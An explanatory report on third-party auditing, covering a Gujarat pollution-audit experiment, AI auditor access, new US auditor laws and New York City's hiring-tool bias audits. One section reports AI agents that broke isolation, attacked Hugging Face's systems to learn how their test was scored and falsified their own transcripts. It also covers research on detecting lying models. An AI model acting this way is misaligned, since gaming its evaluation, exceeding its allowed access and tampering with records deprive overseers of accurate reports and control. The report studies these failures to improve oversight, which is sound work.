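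For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Under the old arrangement, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

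The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

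Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. More honest audit firms joining under the new rules probably doesn't explain the drop. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one set with its audits under the other.

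About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can cancel the effect of a generous fixed fee with a bribe. Repeating the readings helps less if plants can still choose lenient auditors. Randomly assigning auditors fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

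### What carries over to AI audits

A law on AI audits could copy all of these measures. Providers would pay into a pool, and the regulator would choose an auditor from an approved list, set the fee and send a second auditor to repeat some of the work. For a hiring tool, the second check would cost little, because the auditor can recalculate the impact ratio from the same log and ask a sample of applicants whether the log records their outcomes correctly. The regulator could also watch prices, because an audit priced below the cost of the necessary measurements is a warning sign.

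For general-purpose models, the second check is much harder. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams trying to break a chatbot's safeguards may need very different amounts of time. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could also discourage auditors from trying unusual attacks. Random assignment also needs a good supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could take.

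The drop in pollution depended on penalties as well as honest reports. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. An adverse audit in Illinois carries no such penalty by itself, so a more honest report there might change less. AI auditors may also be more honest to begin with than Gujarat's were, which would leave less room for improvement. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

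### Three levels of access

Even an honest auditor can only report on what the company lets them examine.

| What the auditor can use | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: inputs the auditor chooses and the system's answers | How the system handles those inputs, including gaps between groups | Why it behaves that way, and whether the company would notice a fault |
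| Internal documents and logs as well | Whether the company follows its procedures, and what the system did in real use | Whether the records are complete and unaltered |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and staff as well | Whether the model's internal calculations fit its answers, and how a fault arose | Problems that nobody thought to look for |

Cen and Alur consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit. A discriminatory answer is direct evidence about the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Without seeing the developer's code, an auditor can also run the same queries on different systems and repeat them after an update. But an auditor cannot learn from queries what the developer intended or whether it follows good practice.

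How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit must check. An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's selection rates from its answers alone. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so the auditor will need documents and logs, and the law includes access requirements for this.

The length of access and the number of queries allowed matter too. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one arrangement in which outside evaluators could query a model before release with its safety filters off, but only up to a limit per minute or per day. The longest continuous access any of them received was between three and five weeks.

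### What extra access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well extra data or computing can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of the audited model each network could see, how many of the model's answers it had and how large the network was. Their results therefore measure what an audit requires in queries and computing, not in money.

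Access to a model's internal calculations helped little in estimating the gap between its average predictions for two groups, because that gap can be calculated from the model's answers alone. Increasing the number of answers from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. Internal access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

The result was very different when the developer cheated by returning the model's answer to another input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers had a detection score of about 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no matter how many answers it saw. With access to the model's raw scores and all its internal layers (the successive stages of its calculation), the average detection score rose to about 0.7.

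When auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer helped more than thousands of extra transcripts. An auditor with 100 transcripts and the layer scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no layer scored 0.90. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98, and access to further layers added almost nothing.

These results suggest that a query-only audit can support a finding about an impact ratio if the answers are genuine, but may not detect fake ones. That is a serious limitation for any rule that suspends failing products. Internal access would not necessarily catch every lie either. When Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on kinds of lies not used in training, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The tests for fairness and cheating also used very small models with only five inputs,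 so their exact numbers may not hold for commercial systems.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Goyal and colleagues cite the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents as an example of how little authority outside investigators can have. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings and the terms they worked under. Their work was an investigation rather than an audit because they didn't measure OpenAI against a requirement.

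The investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or what OpenAI planned to fix. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a model would want answers to all four of these.

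Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own account, published the same day, also covered what happened before and after. METR had not seen that account before publication and did not check it.

Within these limits, the access was substantial. OpenAI provided more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, but the investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the software that scored their test worked.

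The findings improved as access grew. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 selected transcripts. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and provided a broader set of nearly 1,200. The investigators then substantially expanded and revised their report. An auditor limited to a two-day visit would have had to publish the weaker version.

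Some of the records were unreliable because the agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. At least 7% of the transcripts contained a command that an agent had disguised as another. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out more successful tampering. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose giving an outside party a digital fingerprint of each log, so that later changes can be detected. They also point out that a fingerprint would not show whether the log was complete.

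OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 of free use of its models, which the investigators needed to analyse the transcripts. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

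One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. METR concedes part of this, saying it knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its findings. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and METR disclosed the terms in detail, so the objection is not a good reason to dismiss them. But it does show that refusing a fee isn't enough to make an auditor independent, because an auditor who needs the company's permission to see anything still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

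### Why companies limit access, and what critics propose

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only query a model might work out parts of its design, extract some of its training data or use its answers to train a competing model. Giving outsiders the weights creates another way for them to be stolen, and a stolen copy of a dangerous model could be used without any safeguards. Logs may contain users' private conversations. Cen and Alur add that European regulators must themselves collect only the personal data that is necessary and proportionate.

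But these reasons don't justify refusing all access, and a company can also use them to hide something embarrassing. Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating over all the resources an auditor gets together. A provider that won't reveal how its hiring tool works could supply more records instead. A developer worried about its weights could give an auditor access to one internal layer, which provided most of the benefit in the lie-detection tests.

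Developers can also let auditors see sensitive material without taking it away. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and some developers are trying "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. Embedded evaluators get deeper access, but Goyal and colleagues say outsiders are more independent. AVERI, an organisation founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has also piloted a way to give auditors secure access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These arrangements are voluntary, but companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time.

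Privacy and security are better reasons for redacting a published report than for withholding evidence from the auditor. An auditor can read a private conversation or a description of an attack and publish only the conclusion. If the company redacts the report, the auditor should be free to say whether the redacted material matters, as METR did.

### New rules for auditors

In September 2026 California adopted two laws about who may audit AI. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors it recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fees must not depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation's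 status, taking account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would have had private bodies certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that no longer met their requirements. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. Losing certification would not have forced a developer to stop using a model, but it would have removed this valuable legal protection. The protection would also have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

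The ban on fees that depend on the result is useful, but the larger problem is that a company can hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the report. Gujarat already certified its auditors and could strike them off, yet 29% of audits under its old system falsely reported compliance.

The other California law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Unregistered people and firms may not offer or carry out an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bills. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. One draft, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, included a conflict-of-interest rule about auditors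 whom the audited company had employed in the previous 12 months.

The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, it called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits and breed distrust. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive testified in favour, calling the bill a good first step and saying that businesses would not work without audited accounts. The Chamber had a point, since registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. SB 813 may supply some of the missing standards, but perhaps not until 2028. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run under a 2025 draft of the bill.

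A Virginia law, HB 797, directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider that legislation in early 2027.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, also sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Ghanem and Al-Bander place its impartiality requirements among the existing rules on who controls the auditor. But the standard applies to certifiers of management systems, so it would not by itself qualify anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

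### Too few auditors

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The objection applies more to audits of frontier developers than to audits of hiring tools, which several commercial firms already perform. An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand advanced models, security and company procedures, and many people with that knowledge have worked for the developers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules make auditors more independent but reduce the number of people who qualify.

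AI can do some of the audit work. METR's investigators had far too many transcripts to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. It produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it could tell.

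Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to if they tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula from survey statistics. If *n* reviewers' mistakes have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth only this many independent reviewers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two. The paper also cites research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. Using models from a different company would help, but human auditors still need to check the most important findings themselves.

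A shortage of auditors would matter most under a rule that suspended systems until they passed a new audit. Suppose the approved auditors can do 50 audits a year and the law requires 45 routine ones. If eight systems fail, the auditors can re-audit only five that year. The other three would stay suspended until the next year, even if their providers had fixed the problem within a week.

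## What New York City's annual bias audits have shown

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its experience is the best evidence so far of what happens when audits are mandatory but the law sets no consequence for a bad result. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection consulted the public on two drafts of the rules and began enforcing the final version on 5 July 2023.

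### Which tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, label, rank or recommend job applicants or employees seeking promotion. To be covered, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

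Suppose two employers use the same tool to score job applications. When choosing whom to interview, the first gives the score 40% of the weight, and experience and a written test 30% each. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the same software scores applicants to both. Each employer sets its own weights, and outsiders can't see them.

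*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition. The city kept the condition, as industry wanted. People who knew how the law came about told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition.

The law has other limits. It applies only to jobs done at least part of the time at an office in the city, and to remote jobs attached to one. According to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer doesn't need an audit to search a bank of résumés for people who haven't applied. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but it need not cover age or disability.

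### What stops a tool, and what doesn't

Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent auditor check it and must publish a summary of the results and the date it started using the tool. At least ten business days ahead, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to agree unless another law requires it.

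These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the providers that build the tools. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city can also ask a court to order an employer to comply.

Local Law 144 prohibits an employer from using a tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit, but no impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) is low enough to make using the tool unlawful under that law. Suppose one employer's tool had a ratio of 0.30 for women in an audit last month, and another's had a ratio of 0.98 in an audit 13 months ago. The second employer must stop using its tool until it has a new audit, while the first can continue, and can do so for another year if the ratio is 0.30 again in its next annual audit.

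That employer might still lose a discrimination case if someone brought one, and the published ratio could be useful evidence. A separate agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces local discrimination law.

### Five per cent of employers, and null compliance

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how easily an applicant could find the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report and 12 (4%) a notice.

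The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards graduate jobs. Still, the results suggest that a real applicant would rarely find an audit. Searches often failed even though the students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average.

The figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool's score doesn't carry enough weight for the law to apply, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had the audit done and not published the result. It may also have emailed its notices to applicants, or posted everything on a page that is hard to find. Some of these explanations are lawful and some aren't, and outsiders can't tell which one applies.

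Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A missing audit report can't count as a violation when nobody outside the company can tell whether the law required one. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but can't calculate the share that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer gives it. That would close the largest loophole. It wouldn't end null compliance, because an outsider still couldn't tell whether an employer that posted no audit used such software. To end it, the city would have to require every employer above a certain size to declare which tools it uses, even if it uses none.

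### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published any audits.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, never by sex alone. White applicants did not always have the highest rate. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

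Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386 (about 2%). The two findings can be reconciled because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues examined had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of all reports would contain at least one. Ratios in the same report aren't independent, and the samples differ, but both figures could describe similar tools. A law that failed a tool for one ratio below 0.8 would therefore be far stricter than the 2% figure suggests.

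The audits also left out a lot of information.

| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| No clear statement of which jobs the tool was used for | 62% of audits |
| Test data instead of records of real use | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

Several audits lacked data on race or sex for more than half of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues showed through calculations that gaps like these can hide a low ratio.

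Test data may be worse than real records. Auditors are allowed to use it when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and the city has set no requirements for it. In one case, a random number generator produced the fake applicants' scores. Random scores are unrelated to an applicant's group, so with enough of them the impact ratio would be close to 1 even if the real tool rejected every woman. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

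Audits that use real records can also mislead, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. In a hypothetical example, a call-centre company contributes records of 4,500 men and 4,500 women, and the tool selects 20% of the men and 19% of the women. An engineering firm contributes records of 500 men and 500 women, and the tool selects 20% of the men and 10% of the women. In the pooled data, women are selected at 0.91 times the rate of men. The engineering firm may publish that ratio, even though its own is 0.50.

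A yearly audit should at least show whether a tool is getting better or worse, but some employers and auditors erased the previous year's results by posting the new report at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had 25 reports from 2023 but could find only 13 successors from 2024. Some of those seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report, so they contained no new evidence about the tool. Without version numbers, readers often couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the software between audits. Records like these would make it very hard to identify a tool that had failed twice.

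Companies still made large claims. One provider wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't seem to include the number of applicants in each group.

### How auditors got their numbers

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of whom worked on these audits or related services. Many of the problems they described began with access to data. The law places its duties on employers, but providers often hold the records, and some were reluctant to share them. One interviewee recalled having to be "kind of aggressive" with a provider to get enough data for a proper audit.

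The same interviewee pointed out that the city gives almost no guidance on choosing a sample, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results". The rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees reported that it still happened, often from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the population is. Other clients responded to a bad result by insisting they must have supplied the wrong data.

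The best evidence in the law's favour also comes from the interviews. Several auditors thought it had led companies to document their systems and discuss openly how they should use them. One compared the law to "the first pancake", meaning that a poor first attempt had to come before better ones.

Sixteen people is a small group, many of them sell auditing or consulting services, and they were describing the law's first six months. Their accounts are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often.

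### Seventeen potential violations where the city found one

In June 2025, the head of the enforcing department told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department hadn't received many complaints about hiring tools.

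Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these bias audits. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

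The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found only one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. One company could account for several of these. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped with the technical questions.

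All 32 companies were on the list because outside researchers had already found their audits, so the review could detect flawed audits but not employers that had published none. The department also didn't routinely check audit dates, so employers could exceed the one-year limit, the law's clearest rule, with little risk.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the annual audit requirement and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The refusal to look beyond complaints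 seems the most serious, because applicants have the hardest time complaining about employers that publish nothing.

### What changed in 2026

The department has since become more assertive. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they comply. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and it lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Law firms have a commercial reason to warn clients about tougher enforcement, but the extra staff and money are a real change.

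It is less clear how much of this effort will go into hiring tools. The department's other priorities include personalised prices, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is one of those laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement could lead to more and better audits, but none of these measures sets a minimum impact ratio.

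### Whether the audits have reduced bias

The published audits are not enough to answer this, mainly because employers decide which results the public sees. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and half of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 30 employers with good results publish them but only three with bad results do, about 91% of the published audits show good results. If those three employers take their reports down the next year on legal advice, all of the published audits show good results, although no tool has changed.

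There is some evidence that employers withhold audit results. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also know of one employer that withdrew a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

Employers also have a financial incentive to hide low ratios. A low ratio on a company's website can help someone sue it for discrimination, and such a case could cost far more than the fines for hiding the result, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. The federal government has since retreated from this kind of case, which may have made publishing less risky, but private lawsuits remain possible.

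The law may also have changed hiring in ways the audits don't measure. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for New York City jobs but still used them elsewhere. That exposes fewer people to biased software, but it may or may not reduce discrimination, because recruiters now screen those applicants and nobody has to publish the recruiters' selection rates.

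A fair test would need the results for every covered tool, including the bad ones, and each year's figures would have to remain available. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and having the agency keep all the audits on a public website. Researchers could then follow the same tool from year to year and compare it with the same provider's tools in other cities. The comparison between cities would not show a benefit if New York's audits led a provider to fix its software for all its clients, because the ratios would improve everywhere.

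## Telling persistent failure from chance and manipulation

New York's published audits rarely show whether the same tool failed twice. Even with complete records, two failures wouldn't prove that a tool is biased, because a fair tool can fail by chance. A biased tool can also pass, either by chance or because its provider chose favorable data and timing for the audit.

### How often a fair tool fails

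Suppose a hiring tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, whatever their sex, and an auditor has records for 100 men and 100 women. On average the tool selects 50 of each, but the numbers vary, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 people for each count and about 7 for the difference between them. If the tool happens to select 56 men and 44 women, the impact ratio is 0.79 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

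To fail, the tool's counts for men and women must differ by at least about 11 or 12 people, or roughly 1.6 standard deviations. This fair tool fails about 11.5% of the time, which is the sum of the exact probabilities of every pair of counts that gives a ratio below 0.8 for either sex. The same calculation gives very different answers for other samples.

| Applicants in each group | Fair tool that selects 50% | Fair tool that selects 10% |
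|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fails 11.5% of the time | Fails 59% of the time |
| 500 | Under 0.1% | 24% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 10% |

At a 10% selection rate, the tool selects about ten people from each group of 100. If it selects eleven men and eight women, the ratio is 0.73, so a difference of three people is enough to fail the audit. Audits of very selective employers therefore need much larger samples.

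*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* warned of this problem soon after US agencies adopted the rule. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) simulated employers with two selection stages and no underlying difference between majority and minority applicants. When 24 of 200 applicants were from the minority, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time.

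Small samples also hide real bias. If a tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, a ratio of 0.70, the tool would still pass about one audit in five with 100 people in each group.

The usual remedy is to add a significance test, which estimates how often a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear if the tool treated both groups alike. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. At the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result, and the four-fifths rule would then find adverse impact against men. Even at the larger firm, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time, so the result would miss the conventional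 5% threshold for significance.

Significance alone is a poor test too, because with enough data almost any difference is significant. With 20,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% would differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.98. Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap is better. Roth and colleagues found that adding a significance test to the four-fifths rule removed many of the false alarms, but it also means that more tools that are biased will pass. With 100 people in each group, the combined test would fail the fair tool about 5% of the time and the biased one a little under 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the biased tool under the four-fifths rule alone.

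The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), make an exception for small numbers, allowing investigators to consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. For New York, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino instead want only data from the last 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. Older records make the sample larger, but they may come from a version of the tool that no longer exists. A sensible compromise would be to use older data only if the software and the type of job have stayed the same.

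### One audit, many comparisons

An audit that covers several groups and jobs has many chances to produce a false alarm. If a fair tool has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent comparisons, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result on any of the 20 would count as a failure only if chance would produce it no more than 0.25% of the time.

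*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows with real data how much correcting for false alarms can matter. The study covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by the hiring-software company pymetrics. A position counted as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant. The researchers then applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

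| Group | Positions with adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian applicants | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic applicants | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White applicants | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After the correction, chance could explain most of the results for Hispanic applicants but fewer than half of those for black applicants. A result that chance could explain doesn't prove that the position was fair. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

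Combining all the positions gives a larger sample, but it would have hidden disparities in individual positions in the pymetrics data. Across all positions, the tools recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found a similar pattern at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. But in the shortlisting for full-time jobs the impact ratio was 0.76, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

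A single bad result among many can still deserve attention. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, reports 34 impact ratios, one of them below 0.8. That ratio came from a hiring task in which the model selected 50% of applicants with names suggesting white men and 64.6% of those with names suggesting black women. The result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Because it came from only 24 invented profiles, the researchers treat it as a reason to look further, not as proof of discrimination by a system in use. A law could likewise treat a first failure as a reason for further investigation.

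### How many failures make a pattern

Acting only after repeated failure reduces false alarms. Suppose a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each audit and a faulty one has a 60% chance, roughly as in the combined test above. If the audits are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule for suspension | Sound system suspended within ten audits | Faulty system suspended within three audits |
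|---|---|---|
| One failure | 40% | 94% |
| Two failures in any three successive audits | 4% | 65% |
| Two failures in a row | 2% | 50% |
| Three failures in a row | 0.1% | 22% |

The 40% comes from 1 − 0.95¹⁰. For the faulty system under the two-in-a-row rule, the chance of failing the first two audits is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance of passing the first and failing the next two is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, for a total of about 50%.

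Waiting for a second failure in a row therefore protects sound systems very well, but it is slow. With yearly audits, the faulty system would take an average of 1.7 years to fail once and 4.4 years to fail twice in a row. The rule also never catches a system that fails every other year, even though that system fails five audits out of ten. Suspending systems after two failures in any three consecutive audits would catch this pattern and detect faulty systems sooner, but it would also cause a few more false alarms.

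A larger second audit would help even more. If an audit covered 500 people in each group, the tool that selects 50% of men and 35% of women would fail about 96% of the time, and a fair tool that selects half of its applicants would almost never fail. A regulator could respond to a first failure by ordering a larger audit within a few months, instead of waiting a year to repeat the small one. Very selective employers might not have enough applicants for a larger audit.

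### When a second failure adds little

All these figures assume that errors are independent from one audit to the next. That is reasonable for chance variation in who applies, but not for mistakes in the audit itself. If the log leaves out people who withdrew, or the auditor uses the wrong definition of "selected", the same error can recur every year.

Suppose that 4% of sound systems fail every audit because of such a flaw, and the other 96% each have a 1% chance of failing each audit by bad luck. About 5% of sound systems would then fail any one audit. If each system's audit results were independent, 0.25% of sound systems would fail the first two. With the recurring flaw, about 4% do, or 16 times as many, and most of them fail both times because of that flaw.

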